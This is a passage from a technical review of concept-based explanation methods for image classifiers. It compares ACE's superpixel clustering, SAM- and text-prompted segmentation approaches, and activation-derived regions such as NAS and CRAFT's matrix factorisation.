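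The conditions also favour things that fill many segments. A large part that appears as a single segment, and only at the coarsest setting, can supply at most 50 segments across the class, so its cluster survives only if the part appears in at least 26 photographs. A photograph that is mostly lawn might contain 80 grass segments, and two such photographs would push a grass cluster past 100. Taken literally, the third condition would then keep a cluster that the rule against infrequent clusters is meant to remove.

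Newer methods still have frequency cut-offs. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) presents a method for keeping a classifier's explanations stable while it trains on new data. The method drops concepts that appear in fewer than 15% of a class's pictures, such as "open beak" for birds and "raised paw" for dogs, even though both are plainly visible when they occur. The paper's reason is that rare concepts are unsuitable for constraining the model across a whole class. That is a good reason in that setting, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant to the model.

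### Frequent concepts that shouldn't be there

The filter also relies on meaningless segments being unlike one another. Many superpixels are plain patches of shadow, sky or painted metal that a viewer may not recognize without the rest of the photograph. A network could easily represent these patches similarly, in which case they would form a large, tight cluster that passes every test.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues found that ACE lets through a lot of background. They trained a network that told cracked concrete from sound concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks are the only feature that separates the two classes, so a good explanation should show cracks. They ran ACE three times on the cracked class, each time with a single resolution, and 80% of the concepts showed normal concrete, while 20% showed cracks. On photographs of metal nuts with various defects, ACE with all three resolutions returned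 about ten concepts on average, and only about half of them matched the defects.

People can recognise plain concrete, so it is meaningful. Posada-Moreno and colleagues judged whether a concept fitted the inspection task, so their figures count irrelevant concepts, not segments that people would fail to understand. They also made these judgements themselves, in a comparison with their own method, and read the activations at a later layer than "mixed_8". Still, the result fits the way the filter works, since ordinary concrete fills most of a photograph of cracked concrete and is therefore frequent.

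Importance scores should rank such background low, as they do for asphalt in the police-van class. On the concrete photographs, 70% of ACE's concepts scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of the crack concepts also scored close to zero, so the scores did not reliably separate cracks from background. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute the low crack scores to the way ACE cuts, pads and resizes segments.

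Their own method, SPACE, adds an importance check at the start and still scores the finished concepts with TCAV at the end. It cuts each picture into squares, ranks them with a saliency map, and passes only the top 10% to the clustering step. In both example runs on cracked concrete, it returned a single concept, which showed cracks. This works only if the saliency map is accurate. Discarding unimportant regions first also hides information that ACE reveals. For example, such a method would probably never show the asphalt under police vans, so a reader would not learn that the classifier can recognize the vans without it.

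### Duplicate and incoherent concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE can return several concepts that a person would see as one. For example, wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces came out as separate concepts with similarly high importance scores, and none of ACE's rules merges similar clusters. The paper leaves open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether ACE should combine them. If the network treats them differently, merging them would make the explanation simpler but less accurate.

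The fixed number of clusters may contribute to the problem. k-means returns 25 clusters however many recognisable concepts a class has, so when there are only a few, it has to split some of them. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, call such fixed numbers arbitrary. They instead set the number for each class to its average number of SAM segments per picture. The paper's supplement lists the results for ten classes, from 11 clusters for "airliner" to 20 for "police van". Fewer clusters would probably bring the oceans together, but they could also merge distinct concepts, such as dark tyres and dark road.

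ACE can also return meaningless or incoherent clusters because of errors in the segmentation, the clustering or the similarity measure. Ghorbani and colleagues call such cases rare and report that incoherent concepts never ranked among the five most important in any of the 100 classes. A reader who looks only at the top five is therefore unlikely to see incoherent clusters. But the finding doesn't rule out coherent clusters near the top that are meaningless, such as a cluster of identical grey patches.

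A low score for a jumbled cluster is also hard to interpret. TCAV relies on a direction in activation space that the examples share, and a mixed set may not have a clear one. If a cluster contains police logos and unrelated dark patches, its score could be low even though the classifier depends on the logos. The list of concepts shown to the reader would then omit an important one.

### Discarded segments as lost information

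Later researchers objected mainly that nobody keeps track of what ACE's rules discard. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, criticise ACE for relying on several rules of thumb to discard segments and clusters, both before and after k-means. *CRAFT* (2023), which introduces another concept-extraction method, calls the information lost in this way a possible "cause of concern". It also points out that each segment can belong to only one cluster. A segment that contains a tyre and a strip of asphalt must count as one or the other, so some information is lost even when the segment is kept.

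The objection matters because readers can't tell from a list of concepts how much of the classifier's behaviour it accounts for. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the most important concepts were enough for a correct prediction, but their program assigned every segment of a new picture to its nearest concept, including segments of the kinds that the filter had discarded. The test therefore can't show how much of the classifier's behaviour the explanation misses because of the filtering.

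Vielhaben and colleagues, and later Grobrügge and colleagues, measure how much their concepts leave out. They treat each concept as a set of directions in activation space and collect everything that no concept covers into a remainder. In the networks they study, a class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so they can calculate how much of the weighting the concepts cover. Grobrügge and colleagues found that the concepts covered 79% of the weighting for "police van" and 65% for "airliner", but ACE has no comparable figure.

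Grobrügge and colleagues still follow ACE in discarding clusters of 50 or fewer segments, although they start from 400 photographs per class instead of 50. Their remainder of 21% for "police van" shows how much the concepts leave out, but it could still include an unnoticed watermark that the classifier relies on.

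## Masks from trained segmentation models

A superpixel algorithm can separate a tyre from the road only if their colours differ enough. A trained segmentation model can often separate them even when the colours are similar, because it has learned from examples where objects and their parts usually end. Ghorbani and colleagues decided against such models in 2019, partly because most of them could divide a picture in only one way. SAM, released in 2023, can outline a van, its door and the logo on the door in the same picture. Several groups have since used its masks, or those of its successors, in place of superpixels.

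### Masks with and without names

Semantic segmentation uses a fixed list of classes, so each region has a name, but things missing from the list get no region of their own. For example, a model whose list includes "car" and "road" but not "tyre" will never mark a tyre as a separate region.

SAM has no fixed list of classes. A user marks a point or draws a box, and the model outlines whatever is there without naming it. For explanations, a program usually places a grid of points over the whole picture and collects the resulting masks. SAM 3, a later version, also accepts a short phrase such as "police logo". It returns masks for whatever matches, with a score for how likely the thing is to be in the picture. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that other systems often combine two models to do this. A detector such as Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever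 a phrase describes, and SAM outlines the thing in each box.

Unnamed masks mainly help a segment make sense on its own, since a whole tyre is easier to recognise than a dark patch of one. They do little to make viewers agree on what the segment means, and one viewer may see a bumper where another sees a grille. A text prompt adds a name, which should help viewers agree. Semantic segmentation would help with both parts of meaningfulness, but only for its predefined classes.

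Agreement on a name is weaker than the agreement on meaning that Ghorbani and colleagues asked for, though. Readers shown a printed label all see the same word, even if each would have interpreted the segment differently without it.

### Unnamed masks in a single picture

In *Explain Any Concept* (2023), Sun, Ma and colleagues were the first to use SAM for concept-based explanations. They objected that clusters of superpixels don't necessarily show anything people understand, and that the right superpixel size is hard to choose.

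The method explains one prediction at a time. SAM first divides the picture into segments. A program then hides many random combinations of segments, records the classifier's outputs, and trains a small stand-in model to predict those outputs from a list of which segments are visible. The stand-in reuses the classifier's last layer, so only the part before that layer has to be trained, and only for this picture. The program then uses the stand-in to estimate each segment's Shapley value, which measures how much the segment adds to the score on average, and shows the picture with only the highest-valued segments visible. Explaining one picture took more than 24 hours without the stand-in and about four minutes with it.

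For one photograph of a train, the explanation shows the train, while older methods returned a few pixels, a fragment or the entire picture. Sun and colleagues call each segment a concept, but Grobrügge and colleagues point out that it is only a region of a single image. The explanation doesn't show whether the classifier treats trains in other photographs as the same thing.

SAM's masks often overlap, since the mask for a van contains the mask for its door, and they leave some pixels uncovered. Both are awkward for LIME, which switches segments on and off separately and can't credit a pixel that belongs to none of them. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) deal with this in *Beyond Pixels*, where they present a method called DSEG-LIME. It drops all masks smaller than 500 pixels, which is a square about 22 pixels wide, and arranges the rest in a tree of wholes and parts. To decide which masks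 belong inside which, it computes for pairs of masks

Overlap(s₁, s₂) = |s₁ ∩ s₂| / |s₂|

This is the share of s₂ that lies inside s₁. Suppose the mask for a van has 40,000 pixels, the mask for its wheel has 3,000, and they share 2,900. About 97% of the wheel lies inside the van, but only 7% of the van lies inside the wheel, so the wheel goes below the van in the tree.

LIME then runs on the top level alone, with segments such as the van, the road and the sky. If the reader wants more detail, the program adds the parts of the most important segments, as many as the reader chooses, and runs LIME again. Searching from wholes to parts saves computation, and it is usually safe because hiding a van also hides its logo, so an important logo will normally make the van important. It can fail when parts have opposite effects on the score. If the logo raises the score for "police van" and a ladder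 on the roof lowers it, the van's weight may be near zero, and the program won't add the van's parts.

DSEG-LIME fills the gaps by adding each uncovered region to the nearest segment. Knab and colleagues concede that this makes the segments less distinct. An uncovered strip of road beside a tyre becomes part of the tyre's segment, the same mixing error that occurs with superpixels. Small objects also get merged into larger ones. A 400-pixel logo loses its own mask, so LIME can credit only the door around it.

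### Unnamed masks across a whole class

Grobrügge and colleagues use SAM the way ACE uses superpixels, to find concepts that recur in the pictures of a class. Their method, HU-MCD, runs the largest version of SAM on 400 ImageNet photographs per class. It keeps the finest segmentation SAM produces for each photograph, ignoring masks that cover less than 1% of it. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ResNet50, that limit is 502 pixels, about the same as in DSEG-LIME. But DSEG-LIME starts from coarse masks, such as the whole van, while HU-MCD uses the finer ones, taking the tyre and the rim instead of the wheel if SAM segments all three.

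HU-MCD then records the classifier's activations for each segment, using a form of masking inside the network to limit the influence of the hidden area, and groups the segments by sparse subspace clustering. This algorithm approximates each segment's activations as a weighted sum of the activations of a few other segments, and puts segments that contribute to one another's sums in the same cluster. The results can differ a lot from those of k-means. If one tyre produces the same pattern of activations as another but twice as strongly, k-means may separate them because the two points lie far apart, while subspace clustering can keep them together because both points lie on one line through the origin. HU-MCD summarises each cluster by its main directions in activation space and assigns a new segment to the concept whose directions capture the most of its activations.

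HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph, so in every class the average cluster has as many segments as there are photographs. For "police van", 400 photographs yield about 8,000 segments for 20 clusters, or 400 per cluster. This number of clusters best suits concepts that appear about once in every picture. A watermark in one photograph out of ten would supply about 40 segments, too few to remain a separate cluster, so HU-MCD would either lose it or merge it into another concept.

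SAM outlines whatever is in the picture, including things unrelated to the class. One of the concepts HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people hold the frogs up for the camera. An auditor would want to know whether the classifier uses the hands, which a method limited to the frog could not show.

### Names first, masks second

A text-prompted method starts from a word and looks for the region that fits it. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) built *OCCAM* to explain classifiers that they can query but not open up. It handles each picture in four steps:

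1. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts it finds in the picture. It can use any words it likes.
2. SAM 3 looks for each concept. If it returns no valid mask, the program drops the concept.
3. LaMa, a model that fills holes in pictures with plausible surroundings, paints out one concept at a time.
4. The classifier scores each altered picture, and the fall in its score for the original class is the concept's contribution.

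For a picture x, a version x̃ without concept k, and the class ŷ that the classifier first predicted, the contribution is

s(x, k) = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃)

The method found at least one usable concept in 99.6% of the test images from Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. CE-FAM, an earlier method that locates concepts through the classifier's activations, did so in 82.0%.

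OCCAM stores its results for all pictures in a database of images, classes and concepts, which a language model queries to describe how the classifier treats a class. According to one such description, apparently for the class "macaw", the classifier relies on "high-level category cues". The largest drops came from "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", while "beak" and "eye" had very little effect. But in a photograph of a macaw, at least the first four of those names should lead SAM 3 to the same region, the whole bird. Painting out the bird unsurprisingly makes the classifier stop predicting "macaw", but this doesn't show that the classifier has a category such as "tropical bird". A reader would probably accept all four names because they are correct, but listing them separately makes one finding look like several.

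*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) collects names once per class instead of once per picture. The language model GPT-4o generates attributes that should distinguish the class. For golden retrievers, these were "floppy ears", "thick tail", "golden or cream coat", "black nose", "friendly expression", "wavy fur" and "athletic build". GroundedSAM, which combines Grounding DINO with SAM, then segments each attribute in the pictures of the class and returns no mask if it doesn't detect the attribute.

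An attribute must pass two filters to be kept. Its occurrence rate, the share of the class's pictures in which GroundedSAM found it, must be at least 15%. Its spatial coverage, the area shared by the attribute masks and the object divided by their combined area, must average at least 20% over pictures. GroundedSAM outlines the object from the class name. These filters left 348 concepts for a collection of 200 bird species and 189 for a collection of dog breeds. For ImageNet, Elisha and colleagues give 3,602 in one place and 4,602 in another. Raising both thresholds to 40% cut the ImageNet concepts to 1,022, and lowering them to 5% and 10% gave 5,835. Either change made the explanations score worse on insertion and deletion tests.

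The description of the coverage filter is ambiguous. The formula merges the masks of all the class's concepts before comparing them with the object, but the text describes a threshold that each concept has to pass. If the threshold applies to each concept, a husky's eyes could never reach 20% because they take up a tiny part of the dog, yet the paper gives "blue eyes" as an example of a concept that could be important for huskies. If the threshold applies to the merged masks, small parts can pass, but the filter can't separate good concepts from bad ones within a class.

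On either reading, the filter tends to exclude anything outside the object, such as snow behind a husky, which doesn't overlap with the husky at all. Elisha and colleagues count it as a strength that ConEx excludes spurious correlations, meaning features such as snow that happen to go with a class, but they also suggest using ConEx to find such correlations in classifiers. These aims conflict because, if the classifier relies on snow, an explanation that has filtered out the snow will credit the fur or the ears instead and falsely reassure the auditor.

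For each remaining attribute, ConEx takes 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents the concept, much like the directions in TCAV. Elisha and colleagues compared these directions with directions built from whole pictures. The segment directions scored 0.68 and the whole-picture directions 0.59, where 1 means that a direction points exactly the same way as new examples of its concept. The new examples were also segments, which favours the segment directions, but the gain is consistent with the masks removing background that would otherwise get mixed into the concept.

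Text prompts bring back a weakness of TCAV, which depended on someone thinking of the right concept beforehand. A language model can propose far more concepts than a person could, but it proposes what is usually true of a class, so it would be unlikely to suggest a photo agency's watermark for police vans. Russo and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the language model each picture, so that it might detect the watermark. Elisha and colleagues also warn that social biases in the language model could pass into the explanations.

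### A classifier built on segments

The methods so far explain a classifier that is already trained, so a separate test is needed to show whether it uses the segments. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, instead train a new classifier that takes only segments as input. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, is a concept bottleneck model, a kind of classifier that first scores a picture on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores.

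CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, picks the 32 concepts on the list that best match the picture, or 64 for the largest collections. Grounding DINO and SAM turn them into masks. The program discards masks that are tiny or cover more than half of the picture, merges masks that largely coincide, and keeps up to 15 segments, or 5 for some collections. The classifier then scores each segment on every concept and computes from those scores how strongly the segment supports each class. The final score for class y is a weighted sum over segments:

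ℓ_y = Σ_i α_{i,y} · g_{i,y}

g_{i,y} is the support that segment i gives to class y, and α_{i,y} is the weight that the model puts on the segment. The weights for a class add up to 1. Suppose a bird picture has segments for the beak, the wing and the water, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and support values 6, 4 and 1 for "waterbird". The segments contribute 3.0, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to a score of 4.4. The explanation consists of these same terms. It omits only a constant for each class, because that constant doesn't depend on the picture.

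Eisenberg and colleagues tested SEG-MIL-CBM on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In most training pictures the background matches the kind of bird, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. This reliance lowers accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, where an ordinary classifier got 60.0%, the best other concept bottleneck model 65.1%, and SEG-MIL-CBM 72.0%. The readable explanations came with lower accuracy elsewhere, though. SEG-MIL-CBM was right on 85.7% of all test pictures, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary classifier, and a method designed only for robustness reached 92.9% on the worst group.

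It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the segments. In a separate comparison, the same model got 68.7% on the worst group with the whole picture as its only segment, against 71.3% with proper segments. This difference is small, since results varied by about one point between runs. Removing the part of the training that ties the concept scores to their names left accuracy unchanged at 72.0%, so the meaningful names are there for the reader and don't improve accuracy.

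Eisenberg and colleagues therefore checked whether the names fit. They compared the concepts that contributed to the model's predictions for bird pictures with attributes human annotators had recorded, using a score that rises when the right attributes rank near the top. Random attributes scored 11.2%, the names attached to the most heavily weighted segments scored 17.1%, and the model's own concept contributions scored 18.4%. The names are better than chance, but any single name may be wrong.

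### What a mask cannot isolate

A mask marks a region of an image, but many of the concepts people recognise are properties of a region. A mask for a yellow beak covers the beak's colour, shape and gloss together. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), which takes concepts from a network's activations instead of from masks, lists textures, facial attributes, emotions and actions among the visual concepts it finds. It is hard to decide where to outline an emotion or an action.

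A segment can contain a texture without making clear that the texture is the concept. SAM can do better than a superpixel algorithm on a zebra because it can keep the black and white stripes together in one segment, but a viewer still has to guess that the segment stands for "striped" and not for "zebra". Russo and colleagues left Broden's texture and scene categories out of their tests because the collection has no masks for them, so their results don't show how OCCAM handles a concept such as "striped".

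States and qualities are even harder to mask. When Russo and colleagues applied OCCAM to several classifiers for the class "volleyball", "youth" was one of the most influential concepts for the SigLIP classifier. A mask for "youth" can only cover a young person or part of one. Painting over that area also removes the face, the hair and perhaps the jersey, so the drop in the score can't show that the classifier responds to age. The proposed golden-retriever concepts "friendly expression" and "athletic build" have the same problem.

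Subtypes often share all their parts. Every songbird has a beak, a crown and wings, and species differ in how these look. Eisenberg and colleagues found that their bird classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance when they restricted it to about five active concepts. They attribute this to species that share the same regions but need different subtle cues to identify. HU-MCD has an advantage here because it groups segments by the classifier's activations. If the classifier represents yellow and black beaks differently, they can end up in different clusters, even though SAM outlines both in the same way. The reader still has to work out from the examples that the clusters differ in colour.

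### Unfamiliar pictures and misleading prompts

Segmentation models also do worse on images unlike their training data. Sun and colleagues report that SAM may perform poorly in some visual domains, and that badly chosen segments make their explanations worse. They point to specialised versions of SAM for medical scans, satellite images and drone footage. Knab and colleagues limit DSEG-LIME to domains that need no specialised knowledge. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from photographs of everyday things, such as animals and vehicles, so it's unclear whether SAM would outline the details that superpixels hid from auditors, such as a fine crack in concrete or an identification code on a scanned page.

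A text-prompted model can also find something that isn't there. To measure this, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark called CAFE by using an image generator to edit photographs so that one object became misleading but its outline stayed the same. Human reviewers kept 2,146 of about 48,000 edits. Each picture comes with a correct prompt and a misleading one. Some edits change the object's surface, such as a suitcase with a giraffe pattern, where the misleading prompt is "giraffe". Others change the surroundings, such as a teddy bear in the snow ("polar bear"), or the material, such as a dove made of crystal ("living dove").

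The table shows how often each system accepted the misleading prompt. Lower is better.

| System | Surface changed | Surroundings changed | Material changed | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| OWLv2 (another detector) with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 23.6% |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 checking its masks | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% |

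When SAM 3 accepted a misleading prompt, its mask nearly always covered the edited object, so the outline was good but the name was wrong. This is dangerous in an explanation because a neat outline makes the wrong name look credible. Having the language model GPT-5.5 check the masks helped most when materials had been changed, but made SAM 3 slightly worse when surroundings had been changed.

Grounded SAM 2 is closely related to the systems behind ConEx and SEG-MIL-CBM, so its 94.5% result is a reason for concern about both. ConEx prompts GroundedSAM for every attribute of a class in every picture of that class and relies on it to return nothing when the attribute is out of view. If GroundedSAM tends to accept any phrase, the occurrence rate will be too high and the 15% filter will let through concepts that are rarely visible. The size of this effect is unknown, because Liang and colleagues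 chose their pictures to mislead, used a newer version of the system, and set its acceptance threshold differently. OCCAM is probably less affected, since Gemma 3 proposes names based on the picture and SAM 3 rejects most misleading prompts of the easier kinds.

### Human outlines and the classifier's own categories

Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clarity of their concepts to SAM's training on outlines that people drew. The same fact limits what the concepts can reveal about a classifier. An annotator who traces a wheel has decided that the wheel is one thing and the road another. A segmentation model learns to repeat such decisions, and the explanation then presents them as units of the classifier's reasoning. The methods differ in how much they leave to the classifier:

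| Method | Source of the segments | Source of the names | What depends on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Colour and position | None | Grouping, importance |
| Explain Any Concept | SAM | None | Importance |
| DSEG-LIME | SAM | None | Importance, and which wholes to divide into parts |
| HU-MCD | SAM | None | Grouping, importance |
| OCCAM | SAM 3 | Gemma 3 | Importance |
| ConEx | GroundedSAM | GPT-4o | Concept directions, importance |
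| SEG-MIL-CBM | Grounding DINO and SAM | A fixed list, matched by CLIP | Weights and scores of segments |

The classifier has no influence on the initial boundaries of the segments in any of these methods. Suppose a classifier recognises vans by the dark line where a tyre meets the road. SAM will put part of that line in the tyre's segment and part in the road's. Hiding either segment disturbs the line, so both get some credit, and the reader concludes that the classifier looks for tyres and roads. Both segments are easy to recognise, but neither shows what the classifier uses. Superpixels may not isolate the line either, but they look arbitrary, so a reader is less likely to mistake them for the classifier's own categories.

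A well-placed outline is better evidence about the segmentation model than about the classifier. Eisenberg and colleagues measured how often their model's explanation pointed to annotated parts of a bird. It did so 56.0% of the time, against 4.4% for random pixels, but ranking the same segments by CLIP's scores alone gave 55.9%. SAM and CLIP had already found the bird, and the trained classifier added almost nothing to that result. Eisenberg and colleagues use this measurement only as a check and base their argument on other tests.

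SEG-MIL-CBM avoids part of the mismatch because its classifier receives only segments, so the classifier can't use a line that runs between them unless the masks include it. The classifier can still use something unexpected inside a segment, such as a patch of water that SAM included with a bird's leg. Eisenberg and colleagues say that when the segmenter merges an object with its background, the classifier inherits the failure.

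There is still a good argument for human categories, because the explanation is for people. Sun and colleagues note that an explanation that strictly followed a network's internal workings might be too obscure to understand. Knab and colleagues accept that what users find intuitive may differ from how the model works, so they add separate tests of the model. Human outlines do little harm if the explanation also reports how much of the classifier's behaviour they fail to capture. Of these methods for already trained classifiers, only HU-MCD includes such a figure for a whole class. It left 35% uncovered for "airliner", perhaps because people have no ready outline for that share, or perhaps only because the method discarded some clusters.

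## Regions taken from the model's own activations

SAM draws the same outlines whichever classifier is being explained. The opposite approach first derives regions from the classifier's activations, then tests whether people understand them. If a network responds to the dark line where a tyre meets the road, that line can become its own region instead of being split between two masks. But a region may reflect the network accurately and still mean nothing to a viewer.

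Most of these methods use the layout of the hidden activations. In a convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, each hidden layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each cell in a feature map holds a number for how strongly one learned pattern is present in that part of the picture. Later layers usually have more feature maps, with fewer cells in each. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer has 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells in the classifier VGG-16 and 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells in ResNet50. Each cell in the ResNet50 maps therefore corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

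### Choosing feature maps by their effect on the score

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, treat each feature map in the last convolutional layer as a possible example of a concept. For a given picture and class c, they give map m the weight

α = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c / ∂A_ij

y^c is the class score, A_ij is the activation in row i and column j of the map, and Z is the number of cells. The weight is how much the score would rise, on average over the cells, for a small rise in one cell's activation. The formula comes from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method. CX-ToM keeps the maps with the largest weights, and the area that each one highlights becomes a segment. Akula and colleagues call these segments superpixels, although the program doesn't group pixels by colour.

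Averaging over the cells loses some information. If more activation raises the score in one half of the map and lowers it equally in the other half, the weight is zero, and the program may drop a map that the classifier uses.

CX-ToM's program repeats the selection for every class, including classes that the picture doesn't show. It then groups the segments from all pictures with k-means, removes outliers, and uses TCAV to find the clusters that matter for each class. Like SPACE, CX-ToM scores importance before clustering, so it also misses things the classifier doesn't use.

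The concepts are meant to explain why the network chose one class over another. The program looks for the smallest set of concepts to add or remove that would change the network's answer. To change the answer from goat to sheep, for example, it might add wool and remove the beard and horns. It makes these changes to the activations, not to the picture.

Akula and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16 on 80 ImageNet classes and obtained 57 concepts. Although the regions came from the network itself, the researchers still had to remove noisy concepts by hand because they could not find an automatic way to filter them.

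### Grouping pixels by their activations

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, divide a single picture into regions. Their method, Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), works like a colour-based algorithm that compares activations instead of colours:

1. It runs the picture through the classifier and records the activations at several depths.
2. It enlarges every feature map to the size of the picture, so that each pixel has one number per map.
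3. For each layer, it scales each pixel's list of numbers to length 1 and divides it by the number of maps plus one.
4. It joins the lists from all the layers and sorts the pixels into K clusters with k-means.

Each connected patch of pixels from one cluster is a region. Position isn't part of the comparison, so distant patches can belong to the same cluster. In a photograph of a monkey, the white tail got its own region but shared a cluster with the white fur on the back. SLIC cut the water around a ship into a rough grid, and Felzenszwalb's method gave a car's door handle its own segment, but NAS did neither.

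These examples come from STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They use the last three of five recorded layers of ResNet18, with K, the number of clusters, set to 5. In one photograph of a person by a car, NAS put the person in the same region as the wheels. Boubekki and colleagues argue that the network ranks the person below the wheels in importance because STL-10 has no class for people. This is plausible, but the clustering measures only the similarity of activations, not their importance. The person got a separate region when NAS used ten clusters or included shallower layers.

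The division in step 3 also reduces the influence of the deepest layer. The three layers have 128, 256 and 512 maps, so in the squared distances that k-means uses, a difference in the 128-map layer counts about 16 times as much as an equally large difference in the 512-map layer. The regions therefore probably reflect the middle of the network more than the layer just before the decision.

There is some evidence that the regions fit objects well. Boubekki and colleagues averaged saliency maps of bird photographs within each region and drew a box around the highlighted area. They measured how often the overlap between this box and the true box around the bird made up at least 70% of their combined area. Averaging within the regions raised this rate in 14 of 15 combinations of network and saliency method, by up to 26.8 percentage points. Averaging within SLIC superpixels mostly left it unchanged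 or lowered it.

To see whether the regions match across pictures, Boubekki and colleagues also clustered the activations of all the training photographs of birds together. One of the ten clusters contained heads, tails, long feathers, eyes and, in one picture, a watermark. They conclude that the network treats all of these alike, as signs of a bird. If so, the cluster is faithful but fails the coherency requirement, because people would not group an eye with a watermark. A reader who labels the cluster "bird parts" would miss the watermark.

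NAS can also give different borders each time it runs, because k-means starts from random centres. When Boubekki and colleagues overlaid ten runs, the borders varied around a common average. Another clustering algorithm gives the same result every time, but needs so much computation that they recommend it only for single images.

### Writing a crop as a sum of concepts

NAS assigns each pixel to one cluster, just as ACE does with each segment. *CRAFT* instead describes part of an image as a mixture of several concepts.

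CRAFT starts with the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because leaving them out could hide biases. It cuts rectangular crops from these images and enlarges each crop to the classifier's input size. Crops avoid the grey filling that ACE puts around its segments, and modern classifiers have usually seen crops during training. However, a rectangle around a tyre nearly always contains something else.

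For each crop, CRAFT records the activations at a late layer and averages each feature map over its cells, which gives a list of p numbers. The lists for n crops form a table A with n rows and p columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

minimise ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖², with every entry of U and W at least 0

Each of the r columns of W gives one concept's direction in activation space, which is the pattern of activations that the concept produces. Each row of U gives the weight of every concept in one crop. The expression in double bars adds up the squared differences between the real activations and their reconstruction. The activations themselves must not be negative, which holds for many networks because they replace negative numbers with zero.

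Row i of the table, which describes crop i, is then approximately

A_i ≈ U_i1 · W_1 + U_i2 · W_2 + … + U_ir · W_r

Because no weight or direction can be negative, concepts can only add activation and can't cancel each other, so the sum can be read as a list of the concepts that make it up. The constraint also tends to set many weights to zero, which keeps the list short.

Suppose a layer had only three feature maps, and that NMF had found a direction (8, 0, 2) for "tyre" and (0, 6, 2) for "road". A crop showing a tyre on some road has the activations (8, 3, 3), and

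(8, 3, 3) = 1 · (8, 0, 2) + 0.5 · (0, 6, 2)

The crop therefore has a weight of 1 for "tyre" and 0.5 for "road". If ACE had two clusters centred on the same two points, the crop would be about 3.2 from the tyre centre and 8.6 from the road centre. ACE would put the whole crop in the tyre cluster, so the explanation would count the road in it as tyre.

The two concepts also overlap in activation space, since both activate the third feature map. Its value of 3 is the sum of 2 from the tyre and 1 from the road. Nobody could work out this split from the third map alone, which is one reason to describe concepts as directions across many maps instead of equating each concept with one map, as CX-ToM does.

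### What the factorisation leaves open

*CRAFT* notes that the factorisation is generally not unique. Suppose a second crop shows mostly road and a bit of tyre, with activations (2, 6, 2.5), which equal 0.25 times the tyre direction plus 1 times the road direction. If these two were the only crops, NMF could also use the crops themselves as its concepts, "tyre with some road" and "road with some tyre". Both pairs of concepts would reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't indicate which pair is better.

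A crop of a tyre against the sky could let NMF separate the tyre from the road, since it would show the tyre's activations without any road. If tyres in the photographs always stand on roads, though, NMF may well return a concept that mixes the two. A person knows they are different things, but the factorisation can only use what varies from crop to crop.

Someone must also choose r, the number of concepts. *FACE* uses 25 per class because its faithfulness scores improved sharply up to about that number and little beyond it. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which presents a new kind of classifier also built on NMF, tries every number from 6 to 16. Its score favours concepts whose strongest examples come mainly from one class. This suits a classifier that has to tell classes apart, but it penalises concepts that many classes share, such as asphalt.

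### Splitting unclear concepts and locating them

A concept from a late layer may be hard to understand because the network has already merged several things into it. A classifier has to separate the classes by its last layer, so it tends to give all pictures of one class similar activations, even when they show different things. CRAFT therefore lets the user split an unclear concept at an earlier layer, where its parts may still be distinct. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest weights for that concept, records their activations at the earlier layer, and runs NMF again on only those activations to find sub-concepts.

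Splitting a concept into sub-concepts partly addresses the meaningfulness requirement, since it starts from a person's judgement that the concept is unclear. Experiments with people in *CRAFT* suggest that sub-concepts are somewhat easier to recognise. But an earlier layer may separate crops by colour or texture, and splitting can't make a pattern meaningful if people have no concept for it.

The crops show what a concept looks like, but not where it is in a new picture. To locate it, CRAFT keeps the directions in W fixed and searches for the non-negative weights that best reproduce the new picture's activations. It then calculates how much each weight would change if a pixel changed. Because the weights come from a search rather than a simple formula, CRAFT uses implicit differentiation for this step. This method uses equations that must hold at the best solution to calculate how the weights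 respond to a small change in the activations, without retracing the search. Any gradient-based saliency method can then produce a heatmap for one concept's weight instead of for the class score.

For example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The CRAFT method found two influential concepts and produced a heatmap for each. The paper *CRAFT* labels them "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people shovelling snow often wear ski pants. The explanation makes the mistake understandable, but people chose the labels by looking at the crops. Someone else might have called the trousers "padded clothing" or "white fabric".

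### Keeping the concepts close to the predictions

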